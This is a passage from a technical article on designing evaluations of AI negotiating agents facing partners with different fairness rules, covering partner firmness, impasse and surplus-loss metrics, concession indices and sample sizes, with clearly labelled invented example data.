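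The same researchers tested how such biases affect settlement. They gave 49 pairs of business students 27 pages of material about a motorcycle accident. One student in each pair sued the other for \$100,000, and they had 30 minutes to settle while each side's legal fees grew by \$5,000 every five minutes. If they failed, the plaintiff got the amount a real judge had awarded after reading the same pages. Before the talks, each student guessed this award. The plaintiff's guess was higher than the defendant's by an average of \$6,562 in pairs that settled and \$41,800 in pairs that didn't.

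Half the pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Four per cent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others, and the average gap between their guesses was under \$5,000, compared with more than \$20,000 for the others. In earlier work, simply telling people about the bias had made no difference.

These students disagreed about a fact, what the judge had awarded, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about conflicting fairness rules. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) provides more direct evidence. Negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome were biased towards their own side, and the size of that bias strongly predicted how long costly strikes lasted.

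Each partner should apply the same fairness rule in both roles, even though many people wouldn't, because otherwise the tested agent faces a self-interested partner rather than a principled one. The prompt should also state the facts precisely enough that they can't be disputed. If it says only that A "did most of the work", two agents who both divide by contribution can fail to agree on the split, and the evaluator may mistake this for a clash of rules.

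### Six pairings, two conflicts

Even when the partners hold different rules, the tested agent may have no disagreement to resolve. Suppose the agent favours equal tokens and plays the 100-token game with the three partners in both seats.

| Agent's seat | Partner's rule | Agent claims | Partner claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equal payoffs | 50 | 66.7 | Claims overlap by 16.7 |
| A | Equal tokens | 50 | 50 | Claims match |
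| A | Contribution | 50 | 30 | 20 tokens unclaimed |
| B | Equal payoffs | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 tokens unclaimed |
| B | Equal tokens | 50 | 50 | Claims match |
| B | Contribution | 50 | 70 | Claims overlap by 20 |

Four of the six partners disagree with the agent in principle, but only two of them want tokens that the agent also wants. An agent that never changed its claim could still report agreement in two thirds of its talks, because the other partners' claims don't conflict with its own.

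If the agent played only seat A, it would never have to deal with a contribution partner who wants more than it wishes to give. Playing only seat B would spare it the same difficulty with the equal-payoffs partner. Let $t$ be the number of tokens that the agent's rule gives to seat A, and $r$ the number that the partner's rule gives to seat A. When the agent plays A, the two sides together claim

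$$t + (100 - r) = 100 + (t - r)$$

tokens. When it plays B, they claim

$$(100 - t) + r = 100 - (t - r)$$

One total is above 100 by exactly as much as the other is below it, so an agent paired with a partner who has a different $r$ faces overlapping claims in one seat and leftover tokens in the other. Across these three partners and both seats, an agent that favours any of the three rules gets two overlaps, two matches and two pairings with leftover tokens.

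However, the overlaps differ in size. An agent that wants equal payoffs faces overlaps of 16.7 and 36.7 tokens, and one that divides by contribution faces overlaps of 20 and 36.7. The test is easier for an agent that divides the tokens equally, because its rule lies between the other two.

A simple model gives some idea of how much the size matters. Roth proposed in 1985, in an account that Crawford summarises, that bargainers who see two plausible rules each decide whether to stick to their own or accept the other's, without knowing what the other will do. Write $c_A$ and $c_B$ for the two claims and $o = c_A + c_B - 100$ for the overlap. If A sticks, it gets $c_A$ when B gives way and nothing when B also sticks. If A gives way, it gets $100 - c_B$ for certain. A is indifferent between the two when B sticks with probability $o/c_A$. By the same reasoning, A sticks with probability $o/c_B$,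 and talks fail when both stick:

$$P(\text{impasse}) = \frac{o^2}{c_A\,c_B}$$

In the lottery, the formula gives a failure rate of 22.5 per cent for claims of 50 and 80 tickets, which is between the 17 and 26 per cent that Roth and Murnighan observed when both players knew the prizes. In the token game, it gives 8 per cent for an overlap of 16.7, 11 per cent for 20, and 29 per cent for 36.7. A later experiment showed that the model does not fully explain how failure rates vary among people, and language models may behave differently. But the formula suggests that small overlaps produce few failures, so the evaluator would need many more talks to tell agents apart. Making each token worth 4 points to A would help, because the equal-payoffs partner in seat B would then claim 80 tokens, as in the lottery.

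Pairings with leftover tokens also need a rule for whether the partner accepts more than its claim. If A offers B an even split and B's fairness rule entitles it to only 30 tokens, a strict B might turn down the extra 20. The simplest choice is for partners to accept any offer that gives them at least their claim. An evaluator who wants to study partners that refuse extra tokens can add them separately.

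### How firm the partner is

Each partner's firmness should be specified as a number, $f$, because a description like "fairly firm" is too vague. Suppose a partner that claims $c$ tokens accepts any offer of at least $fc$. At $f = 1$ it never departs from its rule. At $f = 0.9$, the equal-payoffs partner in seat B claims 66.7 tokens but will accept 60. At $f = 0.75$ it will accept 50, so a tested agent that wants equal tokens can get them by waiting. The population needs partners at all three settings, because we can only see whether the agent gives away more than it must when its partner would accept less than it claims.

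Roth and Schoumaker did something similar with people in 1983, as *Nash Bargaining* recounts. Participants with prizes of \$40 or \$10 played 25 games, the first 15 against a computer they believed was another person. Each side stated a demand, and if the demands were incompatible, each could repeat its own or accept the other's. In one version, the computer in the \$10 role opened by demanding 75 to 80 per cent and then repeated its demand. In another, it opened at 70 to 75 per cent but accepted any offer of at least 50 per cent. Because the opening demands were almost the same, a player could find out whether the computer would accept less only by refusing its opening demand.

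The partner also needs a way to move from its claim to its minimum. If it concedes a little every round whatever the tested agent does, it teaches the agent to say nothing and wait. A partner that matches the agent's concessions token for token, down to its minimum, avoids this.

### Stated rules, hidden payoffs and the last offer

A partner can announce its rule ("we should both come out with the same payoff") or only make offers that follow from it. If the partner announces its rule, the test measures how the agent handles the disagreement; otherwise the agent first has to recognise the rule from the offers. An evaluator who runs both versions can treat the difference in results as a measure of how well the agent recognises the rule.

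A single demand made without explanation is rarely enough to identify a partner's rule. Partners who don't explain themselves should therefore play several games in which the value of a token to A varies, because only the equal-payoffs partner changes its claim when that value changes.

The agents also may or may not know each other's payoffs. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models bargain with copies of themselves over the price of a single good. In one condition, each agent knew only its own cost or value. In another, it also learned whether any price would benefit both sides. In a third, it saw both the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The researchers scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal division of the surplus.

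With up to six messages, going from intermediate to full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok's agents agreed more often with full information, in 100 per cent of talks instead of 80, but their deals were much more lopsided. If all the deals in each condition had been the same, the split would have gone from roughly 67:33 to 96:4. Seven of the ten models did better with full information and three did worse.

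The researchers told their agents to maximise their own gain and gave them no fairness rule, so these results probably reflect bargaining power more than principle. They still show that what each agent knows about the payoffs matters. The main version of a norm accommodation test should show both agents all the payoffs, because without them a partner who wants equal payoffs can't calculate its claim and the tested agent can't check it. A second version with hidden payoffs would show how much worse the agent does when it has to take the partner's word for them.

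The number of rounds affects how the surplus is divided. Erdogan and colleagues found that when talks allowed only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers with full information took 97.3 per cent of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4 per cent if they replied. With six messages, they took 74.5 per cent if they opened and 32.6 per cent if the buyer did. Opening remained a large advantage for Grok 4.7 sellers even with six messages, as they took 98.7 per cent when they opened and 17.4 per cent when the buyer did. Very short talks therefore reveal little about anyone's idea of fairness, and the advantage of opening is another reason to let each side open equally often.

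A known final round also causes problems. In the six-message talks with full information, GPT-5.1 made the last possible offer in 56.7 per cent of negotiations, and in about three quarters of those it asked for a larger share than in its previous proposal. People also tend to settle just before a deadline, so cutting talks short may turn slow agreements into impasses. One option is to allow at least six messages and then end the talks at random, so neither agent knows which offer is last.

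### Rules kept back from development

If developers can practise against all the partners, their agent may simply memorise three replies, so the evaluator should hold some rules out for the test. Division by effort is a good candidate, because it resembles the contribution rule but gives different answers when one side has better tools. Division by need is another. If B must have 60 tokens to pay its rent and believes that such needs come first, it will claim 60 tokens for a reason that isn't part of any of the other three rules.

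Three rules, two seats, three levels of firmness, rules that are either stated or unstated, and two options for who opens make 72 combinations. Twenty talks per combination come to 1,440, not counting any with held-out rules or hidden payoffs.

### Code or a prompt?

A scripted partner asks for exactly 66.7 tokens and accepts what its firmness allows, every time it is run. But it can't respond to an argument it wasn't programmed for. If the tested agent suggests tossing a coin to choose between the two rules, a person might agree, while the script will probably just repeat its last offer. A language model instructed to hold a rule can discuss the coin toss, but it may not hold the rule afterwards.

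Prompted partners may also fail to agree for reasons unrelated to fairness. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five language model agents negotiated regulations over fifteen turns, after which an authority decided any issue still open. Without structured notes, the agents failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs, but they reached a deal in most runs when they kept short private notes on concessions and open issues. Hand-coded agents with textbook concession strategies also agreed in most runs under the same rules.

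Andric's negotiations had five parties, several issues and a fallback that carried no penalty, so talks in the two-player token game are unlikely to fail as often. Earlier studies of two-party talks found agreement more than 90 per cent of the time. But giving agents a notebook was enough to move the outcome from almost no deals to mostly deals. If some partners kept notes and others didn't, an evaluator could mistakenly blame the tested agent for the difference. The transcripts might not reveal the mistake. In one scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 in reasoning mode softened its position in 93 per cent of runs but never reached agreement.

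Other work suggests that a prompt affects what a model accepts more than what it offers. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, gave three models the traits of 1,000 real people and had them play the ultimatum game with 100 coins. The models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins without these personas, but refused unfair offers more often with them, much as people do. For GPT-4o, the full set of traits reduced the gap between the model's acceptances and people's by 69 per cent, but the gap in offers by only 18 per cent. The models are now old, but the result is a reason to check a partner's offers separately from its acceptances.

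The form of the prompt also affects how much a model's behaviour changes. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making Llama-3.3-70B more altruistic in the same game. A simple persona changed its behaviour less than direct intervention in its internal activations did. Prompts with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning narrowed the difference. An evaluator should therefore add several examples of offers that the partner accepts and refuses, rather than rely on a line like "you believe in equal payoffs" alone.

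### What negotiating instructions changed in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers evidence from a market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then traded without further human input. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000.

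Some employees asked their agents to bargain aggressively. These agents sold items for about \$6 more, but the employees had also set asking prices about \$26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the effect was around \$1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or the prices buyers paid. The agents were not simply ignoring their instructions, since one whose employee asked it to talk like an exasperated cowboy did so throughout its listings and its haggling over a bicycle.

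This result does not establish that instructions have no effect. The employees chose their own instructions, and Claude decided from the interviews which ones counted as aggressive. The estimated effect on the chance of a sale was 5.2 percentage points (p = 0.43), which by a rough calculation is compatible with anything from an 8-point drop to an 18-point rise. Anthropic notes some tension with another study, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

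Still, the pattern suggests that a partner prompted to "be firm" may sound firm but settle where it would have settled anyway. Giving the partner an exact claim and an exact minimum is safer, and the evaluator can check both. All prompted partners should also run on the same model. In Project Deal, Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for \$2.68 more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid \$2.45 less as a buyer. If the equal-payoffs partner ran on one model and the contribution partner on another, the evaluator could not separate the effect of the rule from that of the model.

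Another option is to let code choose every offer and decide which offers to accept, while a language model only writes the messages. A program compares the numbers in each message with the code's and requests a new draft if they differ. This partner can explain itself in natural language, but the agent can't persuade it to abandon its rule. It still can't accept a coin toss unless someone has written code for that, and the language model might justify a correct number with a principle that isn't the partner's. A reasonable plan is to use such partners for the main scores and fully prompted ones for a smaller set of negotiations where the agent can try unusual proposals.

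### Checking a partner before the test

An evaluator can check whether a partner follows its rule by giving it games in which the three rules lead to different claims. The table shows what a partner in seat B should claim. A token is always worth 1 point to B.

| Value of a token to A | Tokens A produced | Equal payoffs | Equal tokens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 66.7 | 50 | 30 |
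| 4 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 33.3 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 66.7 | 50 | 60 |

In each game, the evaluator asks the partner for an opening proposal and then makes it a range of offers, each in a fresh conversation. The lowest offer the partner accepts should equal its claim multiplied by its firmness. The evaluator also runs the same games with the seats reversed to check whether the partner keeps its rule when that rule gives it fewer tokens. A partner that divides by contribution in seat A but switches to equal payoffs in seat B fails.

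The evaluator should judge the partner by the offers it makes and accepts, not by its explanations. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues examined, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the counteroffer raised the model's own share from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers worse than no deal in 8.9 per cent of negotiations when it knew only its own values, but never when it had full information. A partner that makes such mistakes will sometimes accept a deal that its rule forbids.

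Single offers test a partner only mildly, because the tested agent will also argue with it. The evaluator should also run whole negotiations in which another model tries to talk the partner out of its rule, with appeals to sympathy, arguments for rival principles and threats to walk away. A partner with a firmness of 0.9 may drop to 90 per cent of its claim under this pressure, but no further.

A handful of clean runs proves little. Andric notes that when 15 runs out of 15 end the same way, the 95 per cent lower bound on the underlying rate is only 0.80. By the same formula, a partner that never breaks its rule in $n$ trials could still have a true failure rate as high as

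$$\frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}$$

That is 20 per cent after 15 trials. The partner needs 73 trials without a lapse to bring it down to 5 per cent.

Some prompted partners will pass screening but then drop their fairness rule during the test, most likely with the agents that push hardest. Counting these talks as ordinary agreements gives a stubborn agent credit for a deal the partner made by dropping its rule. Excluding them removes the talks in which that agent was most stubborn. The evaluator can instead mark these talks, report how many there were for each tested agent, and repeat the same pairings with a partner whose offers come from code.

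## Measuring impasse, lost surplus and compromise

An evaluator needs to know how often talks fail, how much value the two sides leave uncollected, and which side moved towards the other, because an agent can avoid every impasse by giving in or protect its share by letting talks fail. Sixty games with invented results illustrate how the same agents can score differently on these measures.

### Sixty invented games

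The three tested agents all favour equal tokens. Each plays the 100-token game with three partners, one who wants equal payoffs, one who wants equal tokens and one who divides by contribution. It plays each partner ten times as A and ten times as B, for 60 games in total. Claims overlap in 20 of these games, when the agent plays A with the equal-payoffs partner or B with the contribution partner. In the other 40, the agent proposes an even split and the partner accepts.

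The first agent insists on 50 tokens. The second offers the midpoint between the two claims and concedes no more than that. The third gives the partner whatever the partner's rule requires. The results also depend on the partner's tolerance, which is the number of tokens below its claim that it will accept. A tolerance of 10 tokens corresponds to a firmness of about 0.85, and a tolerance of 5 corresponds to about 0.93.

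| Agent (invented data) | Partner's tolerance | Impasses in all 60 games | Impasses in the 20 overlapping games | Agent's tokens as A, overlapping | Agent's tokens as B, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on 50 | 5 or 10 | 33% | 100% | no deal | no deal |
| Offers the midpoint | 10 | 0% | 0% | 41.7 | 40 |
| Offers the midpoint | 5 | 33% | 100% | no deal | no deal |
| Always yields | 5 or 10 | 0% | 0% | 33.3 | 30 |

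The midpoint agent behaves the same way in both of its rows. Its offer leaves the equal-payoffs partner 8.3 tokens short of its claim and the contribution partner 10 short, so lowering the tolerance from 10 to 5 takes the agent from agreement with both partners to agreement with neither. An evaluator who tests only one level of tolerance could therefore report either result for the same agent.

### Impasse rate

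Let $n_i$ be 1 if game $i$ ends without a deal and 0 if it ends with one. Let $G$ be the set of games in which some deal would leave both sides better off than no deal, and let $O$ be the games in $G$ where the claims overlap. The two rates are

$$I = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} n_i, \qquad I_O = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O} n_i$$

For the agent that insists on 50 tokens, $I$ is 33 per cent and $I_O$ is 100 per cent. $I$ depends on how many pairings without a conflict the evaluator included. Adding 60 more such games would halve it, although the agent would still fail in every game with a conflict.

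The restriction to $G$ matters because walking away is the right decision when no deal could benefit both sides. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models haggle over a price with a programmed counterpart. It measured an agreement rate in negotiations where the buyer's limit was above the seller's, and a false agreement rate in those where it was below. An agent that accepts everything would have a perfect agreement rate but a terrible false agreement rate. Of the 13 models, 12 made no false agreements in 600 impossible negotiations each, and the other made one.

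In the token game, any split that gives both sides some tokens is better than the zero points they get without a deal, so the test also needs versions where no split is better for both. The evaluator could let A earn 150 points without a deal and B earn 40. A would then need more than 75 tokens and B more than 40, so they should not make a deal.

Even with these precautions, the impasse rate doesn't measure the terms of a deal. Zhang and colleagues included a simple program that moved 30 per cent of the remaining distance towards its own limit with each offer. It reached a deal in 99.9 per cent of the negotiations where one was possible, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 per cent. But it kept only 38.7 per cent of the surplus, averaged over all those negotiations, while Claude kept 69.4 per cent. Nearly all of the other 61 per cent went to the program's counterpart, so little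 surplus was lost.

### Surplus lost

Two sides can lose surplus by failing to agree, by signing a deal that both could have improved on, or by taking too long. Let $a$ be the fraction of the games in $G$ that end in a deal, $e$ the fraction of the available surplus that a deal captures, $\tau$ the round in which the sides agree, and $\delta$ the fraction of value that survives each extra round. With bars for averages over the deals, the total loss is

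$$L = \underbrace{(1 - a)}_{\text{no deal}} + \underbrace{a\,(1 - \bar{e})}_{\text{poor deal}} + \underbrace{a\,\big(\bar{e} - \overline{e\,\delta^{\tau - 1}}\big)}_{\text{delay}}$$

For Liang and Xu's supply-contract study, the formula gives losses of 1.1 percentage points from failed talks, 3.5 from poor deals and 29.2 from delay, assuming the failed talks were worth about as much as the others.

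The largest loss comes from delay, and it is also the loss that depends most on an assumption. Liang and Xu gave the buyer and seller discount factors between 0.4 and 0.9, and they treat the result as a stress test because a round between two models takes only seconds. The choice of discount factors can change how the models rank. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max both captured 98.7 per cent of the surplus before discounting for delay. Gemini needed 2.45 rounds on average and kept 79.3 per cent after discounting, the best result in the study, while Qwen needed 3.75 rounds and kept 50.8 per cent, the worst.

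Delay should count as a loss when waiting uses up something valuable, such as the time of a person who has to approve every offer. In the token game, an agent in seat A could hold out until an equal-payoffs partner with a tolerance of 10 accepts 56.7 tokens. The agent would keep 43.3 tokens, 4 per cent more than the 41.7 it could have had at the midpoint. If each round reduces the value of a deal by 2 per cent, two extra rounds cancel that gain. An evaluator can report the loss without delay first and then show how it changes with $\delta$.

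### Total points or distance to the frontier?

The formula for $L$ does not specify how to measure $e$, the quality of a deal. One way is to divide the total gain by the largest total possible. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this for exercises from business school negotiation courses, and calls the surplus the total pie. In a job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4 per cent of the maximum.

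Measuring lost surplus against the largest possible total makes sense if the two sides can pay each other, because they can then share a larger total so that both come out ahead. In the token game they can't pay each other, and the only way to reach the largest total, 200 points, is to give A every token. Two agents who both believe in equal payoffs and agree on them at once score a combined 133.3 points. The measure counts a third of the surplus as lost, although neither agent could have gained without a loss to the other.

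Adding up points, which in effect applies the utilitarian rule, also gives odd results for the invented agents. When the yielding agent plays A and accepts equal payoffs, the total is 133.3, less than the 141.7 at the midpoint. When it plays B and accepts division by contribution, the total is 170, more than the 160 at the midpoint. The agent gives way completely in both cases, and it scores worse than the midpoint agent in one seat and better in the other only because tokens are worth more to A.

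An alternative is to measure how much both sides could have gained together. The Pareto frontier is the set of Pareto-optimal deals. Starting from a deal with payoffs $x$, the evaluator increases both sides' gains over the disagreement point $d$ in the same proportion until they reach the edge of the possible payoffs $S$:

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{\max\{\lambda : d + \lambda (x - d) \in S\}}$$

Suppose each agent takes 40 tokens and they leave 20 unused. Both could have had 25 per cent more, so $\lambda$ is 1.25 and $e$ is 0.8. Every split that uses all 100 tokens scores 1, however unequal it is. By this measure, the insisting agent loses a third of the surplus over the 60 games, entirely through impasse, and the yielding agent loses none.

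Studies of human negotiators face the same problem. *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies* (Tripp and Sondak, 1992) examined impasse rates and Pareto efficiency as outcome measures. *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations* (Clyman, 1995) showed that every possible measure of joint performance favours some way of dividing the gains in at least some settings. For example, the 20 unused tokens are worth 40 points if A would have received them and 20 if B would have, so the size of the loss depends on how they should fairly have been divided. The formula above keeps the two sides' gains in their existing proportion, which is also a choice. It is still the better default here because, unlike the normalized score of Stastny and colleagues, it doesn't rank one complete split above another.

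All these measures assume that the evaluator knows what the negotiators want. Clyman and Tripp (2000), in *Discrepant Values and Measures of Negotiator Performance*, argue that researchers can mistake good performance for bad, or bad for good, when negotiators care about something other than the points the researchers count. An agent whose owner wants a good relationship with the partner may give up tokens on purpose. The prompt should therefore state the owner's goal, and the evaluator should score the agent on that goal.

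Combining agreement, deal quality and speed into one score makes the results harder to interpret. In AgenticPay, Liu and colleagues give 20 points for any valid deal and up to 80 more for its quality $Q$, then take off 1 per cent for each round after the first. A failed negotiation scores about −2.6. Ignoring delay, an agent that always reaches a deal with a quality of 0.3 scores 44. An agent that fails in a quarter of its negotiations but reaches a quality of 0.5 in the rest also scores about 44. A developer would need to help the first agent find better terms and the second reach agreement more often.

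### Who gave way?

A simple index can show how far the agent moved towards its partner's rule. Let $s_0$ be the share the agent's default rule gives it, $s_p$ the share the partner's rule gives it, and $s$ its share in the final deal:

$$C = \frac{s_0 - s}{s_0 - s_p}$$

The concession index is 0 if the partner gave way completely and 1 if the agent did. The yielding agent scores 1 in both overlapping pairings. The midpoint agent scores 0.5 in both when its partners accept, because $(50 - 41.7)/(50 - 33.3)$ and $(50 - 40)/(50 - 30)$ both equal one half. The index is illustrative, not an established measure, and it has several limits.

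The index applies only to deals, so the insisting agent has no score in the overlapping games. An agent that fails to reach a deal in nine talks out of ten and wins the tenth outright would score 0, the same as an agent that persuades every partner. The evaluator therefore has to report the index next to $I_O$.

The index also makes sense only where the two sides' claims overlap. If the agent plays A with a contribution partner and accepts 70 tokens instead of its usual 50, the formula gives $(50 - 70)/(50 - 70) = 1$. A value of 1 means the agent gave way completely, but it gained 20 tokens. When both sides hold the same rule, the denominator is zero, so the index is undefined.

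The evaluator has to measure the agent's default share separately, because opening offers may be exaggerated. Suppose an agent that would be content with 50 tokens opens by asking for 70 and settles for 41.7 with an equal-payoffs partner. Using 70 as the default instead of 50 would raise the index from 0.5 to 0.77, making the agent look more generous only because its opening request was higher.

A high index doesn't reveal whether the concession was necessary. If the claims overlap by $o$ tokens and the partner has a tolerance of $k$, with $k$ no larger than $o$, the smallest concession that can produce a deal is

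$$C_{\min} = 1 - \frac{k}{o}$$

With a tolerance of 10, $C_{\min}$ is 0.4 when the agent plays A and 0.5 when it plays B. The midpoint agent therefore concedes slightly more than it has to as A and exactly enough as B. The yielding agent concedes 0.6 too much as A and 0.5 too much as B. If the partner never departs from its claim, $C_{\min}$ is 1 and the agent can get a deal only by yielding. The difference $C - C_{\min}$ is the amount the agent conceded unnecessarily, but the evaluator can calculate it only if the partner's tolerance is a known number.

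Final shares also don't show how the agent reached the deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) records how far the first offer is from the middle of the range of possible deals, the number of rounds, and the agent's rigidity, which is the fraction of turns in which it repeats its offer or refuses to concede. An agent that refuses four times and then proposes the midpoint has a rigidity of 0.8, and one that proposes the midpoint immediately has a rigidity of 0. If the partner accepts, both agents have a concession index of 0.5, but only the first tried to find out whether the partner would accept less.

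### Five forms of compromise

Suppose the tested agent plays A and wants 50 tokens, and the partner's rule would give it 33.3. They could settle at the midpoint of 41.7. If they play several games, they could alternate between the two rules, so the agent gets 50 tokens in one game and 33.3 in the next. They could also toss a fair coin to choose a rule. All three methods give the agent 41.7 tokens on average and a mean concession index of 0.5.

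Taking turns and tossing a coin produce an index of 0 or 1 in each game. An evaluator couldn't tell from the final splits alone whether an agent tosses coins or randomly gives in half the time. The evaluator has to check that the transcript contains an agreement to toss and that the agent accepts the result when it loses. Taking turns requires at least two games with the same partner and a memory of the first. The side that gives way first also has to trust the other to do the same later.

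A partner may accept a procedure but refuse some of the splits it can produce. An equal-payoffs partner with a tolerance of 5 would turn down an offer of 50 tokens, yet it might agree to a toss that gives it either 50 or 66.7. The evaluator needs to decide before the test whether agreeing to the toss binds the partner to the result, because a partner that checks each split against its minimum will reject the result every time it loses.

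The two sides can also settle a dispute by adopting a third rule that neither started with. If A divides by contribution and claims 70 tokens while B wants equal payoffs, both may accept equal tokens as a simple alternative. A then gets 50 tokens, which is hard to distinguish from the midpoint between the two claims, 51.7. Raising the value of a token to A from 2 points to 4 makes the two outcomes easier to tell apart. Equal payoffs would then give A 20 tokens, so the midpoint falls to 45 while the equal-tokens rule still gives 50.

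The last form, a trade across issues, requires a second good to divide, such as 20 blue tokens worth 1 point each to A and 3 to B. An agent in seat A that wants half of everything would get 110 points and leave B 80. A partner in seat B that wants equal payoffs would take all the blue tokens and leave A 53.3 of the ordinary ones, for 106.7 points each. If A instead gets 56 ordinary tokens and B gets everything else, A has 112 points, 2 more than under its own rule, and B has 104, about 2.7 fewer than under its own.

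The concession index does not reflect A's concession here. Measured in points, it is $(110 - 112)/(110 - 106.7)$, or about −0.6, even though A gave up every blue token it would have claimed. For games with several issues, the evaluator should report both sides' payoffs, the distance to the frontier, and which issues each side conceded.

### Which compromises people endorse

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the best compromise between three equally large groups. Each problem offered three proposals for a local health service. In one example, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by \$1 for one group and \$101 for each of the others, while another cuts it by \$51 for everyone. The first has the larger total saving, \$203 against \$153, but the Nash rule favours the second because it compares the product of the three groups' savings,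 which is 132,651 for the second and 10,201 for the first.

The researchers had to search for problems in which the two rules chose different proposals, because this happened in only 162 of the 19,657 possible problems with outcomes of 1, 51 or 101. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area showed the total, a three-dimensional chart whose volume showed the product, or both.

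| What participants saw | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |

People preferred the proposal with the largest product even when they saw the area chart, which should have drawn their attention to totals. They also preferred it to the proposal that was best for the worst-off group and to the one with the highest total after a penalty for inequality. The evidence from participants who saw only numbers is weaker. When both rules picked the same proposal, only 42 per cent of these participants chose it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing, so many of them probably struggled with the figures.

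For the token game, the study gives some support for treating an even split, which has the largest product, as a better compromise than the utilitarian outcome. However, participants judged other people's gains and had nothing at stake, whereas negotiators' views of fairness tend to favour their own side. Participants also couldn't choose a coin toss, a trade or turn-taking, the last of which Moore and colleagues suggest for later work.

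They gave the same problems to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of charts. A 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the largest product even more strongly than people did. But in the problems with outcomes of 1, 51 or 101 where both rules agreed, it beat guessing only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. With outcomes drawn at random between 1 and 101, it beat guessing in every condition. Smaller models performed closer to chance. These models are too old for the results to reveal much about current ones. The problems where the rules agree are still a useful check before using a model to judge compromises, because a model that can't find the proposal both rules favour isn't ready to judge cases where the rules disagree.

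### How many games are enough?

In the invented example, only 20 of the 60 games provide information about how an agent handles a conflict. An agent with no failures in 20 independent games could still have a true failure rate of up to 16 per cent, using the same 95 per cent bound as for checking partners. An evaluator who used all 60 games would get a bound of 6 per cent, but it would apply to the failure rate across all games, not the rate in games with a conflict.

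Comparing two agents takes more games. If one fails in 20 per cent of overlapping games and another in 40 per cent, the evaluator needs about 80 such games per agent for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the six pairings are played equally often, each agent needs about 240 games in total.

Repeating a game doesn't always add much information. If a model gives nearly the same answers each time, ten runs of one pairing are almost the same observation ten times over. For $n$ games in groups of $m$ repeats, with a correlation of $\rho$ between repeats, the effective sample size is

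$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

If two overlapping pairings are each repeated ten times, with a correlation of 0.5, the 20 games provide less information than four independent games. Liang and Xu ran each condition 15 times at a setting that lets the model's answers vary. Zhang and colleagues set the random variation in answers to zero and ran every model once through the same set of 1,800 different negotiations. Their 95 per cent intervals for the share of surplus an agent kept extended about 1.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. Their design suits the token game better because the evaluator can change the value of a token, the amount each side produced and the wording, then compare agents on identical games.

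More games make the estimate for these partners more precise. But if the partners hold only three fairness rules between them, even a narrow interval doesn't show how the agent would behave with a partner who holds a fourth.

### Partner weights and rankings

Any average over partners depends on the mix of partners. In the overlapping games, the yielding agent keeps 31.7 tokens on average. The midpoint agent keeps 40.8 if its partners have a tolerance of 10 and nothing if they have a tolerance of 5. It ranks first, with an average of 32.7 tokens, if 80 per cent of partners have the higher tolerance, and second, with 28.6, if 70 per cent do. The order changes at about 78 per cent.

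The mix of partners' rules can also change which agent has the lower impasse rate. Suppose agent X fails to reach agreement in 20 per cent of its overlapping games with equal-payoffs partners and 60 per cent of those with contribution partners, while agent Y fails in 50 and 40 per cent respectively. If both kinds of partner have equal weight, X has the lower overall rate, at 40 per cent against Y's 45. If contribution partners count twice as much, X's rate rises to 46.7 per cent and Y's falls to 43.3.

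A more elaborate ranking model doesn't necessarily avoid this. Zhu and colleagues had each model meet every other model six times in each role and balanced who spoke first. They then estimated a skill $\theta$ for each model from its share of the pie. In their formula, the expected share of model $i$ against model $j$ rises with

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \gamma x + \phi$$

where $\gamma x$ corrects for who speaks first and $\phi$ for the advantage of a role in a given scenario. These corrections would be useful in a bargaining test too. But each agent has only one skill value, so the formula has no term for an agent that does well with contribution partners and badly with equal-payoffs ones. It also ranks agents by how much they take, which would put the yielding agent below the midpoint agent whenever both reach a deal.

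The weights should reflect the mix of partners an agent will meet in use. A company whose agent buys from suppliers might estimate the weights from past disputes. If nobody knows the mix, the evaluator can publish the results for each partner separately, along with the weight at which the ranking changes. The ranking of X and Y changes when contribution partners make up 60 per cent of the overlapping games.

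## How language models fare against partners who bargain differently

No published experiment appears to have had a language model bargain with partners who each hold a different fairness rule and counted the impasses and lost surplus, though one could easily have gone unnoticed in such a fast-growing literature. The closest studies vary something else about the partner, such as its goodwill, its aggressiveness or the company that built it. They provide only partial evidence, mostly about difficult partners. Stastny and colleagues warned in 2021 that AI systems trained separately might follow incompatible norms in bargaining, much as countries disagree about fairness in climate talks, but they tested only small learning agents that couldn't talk.

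### Two near misses

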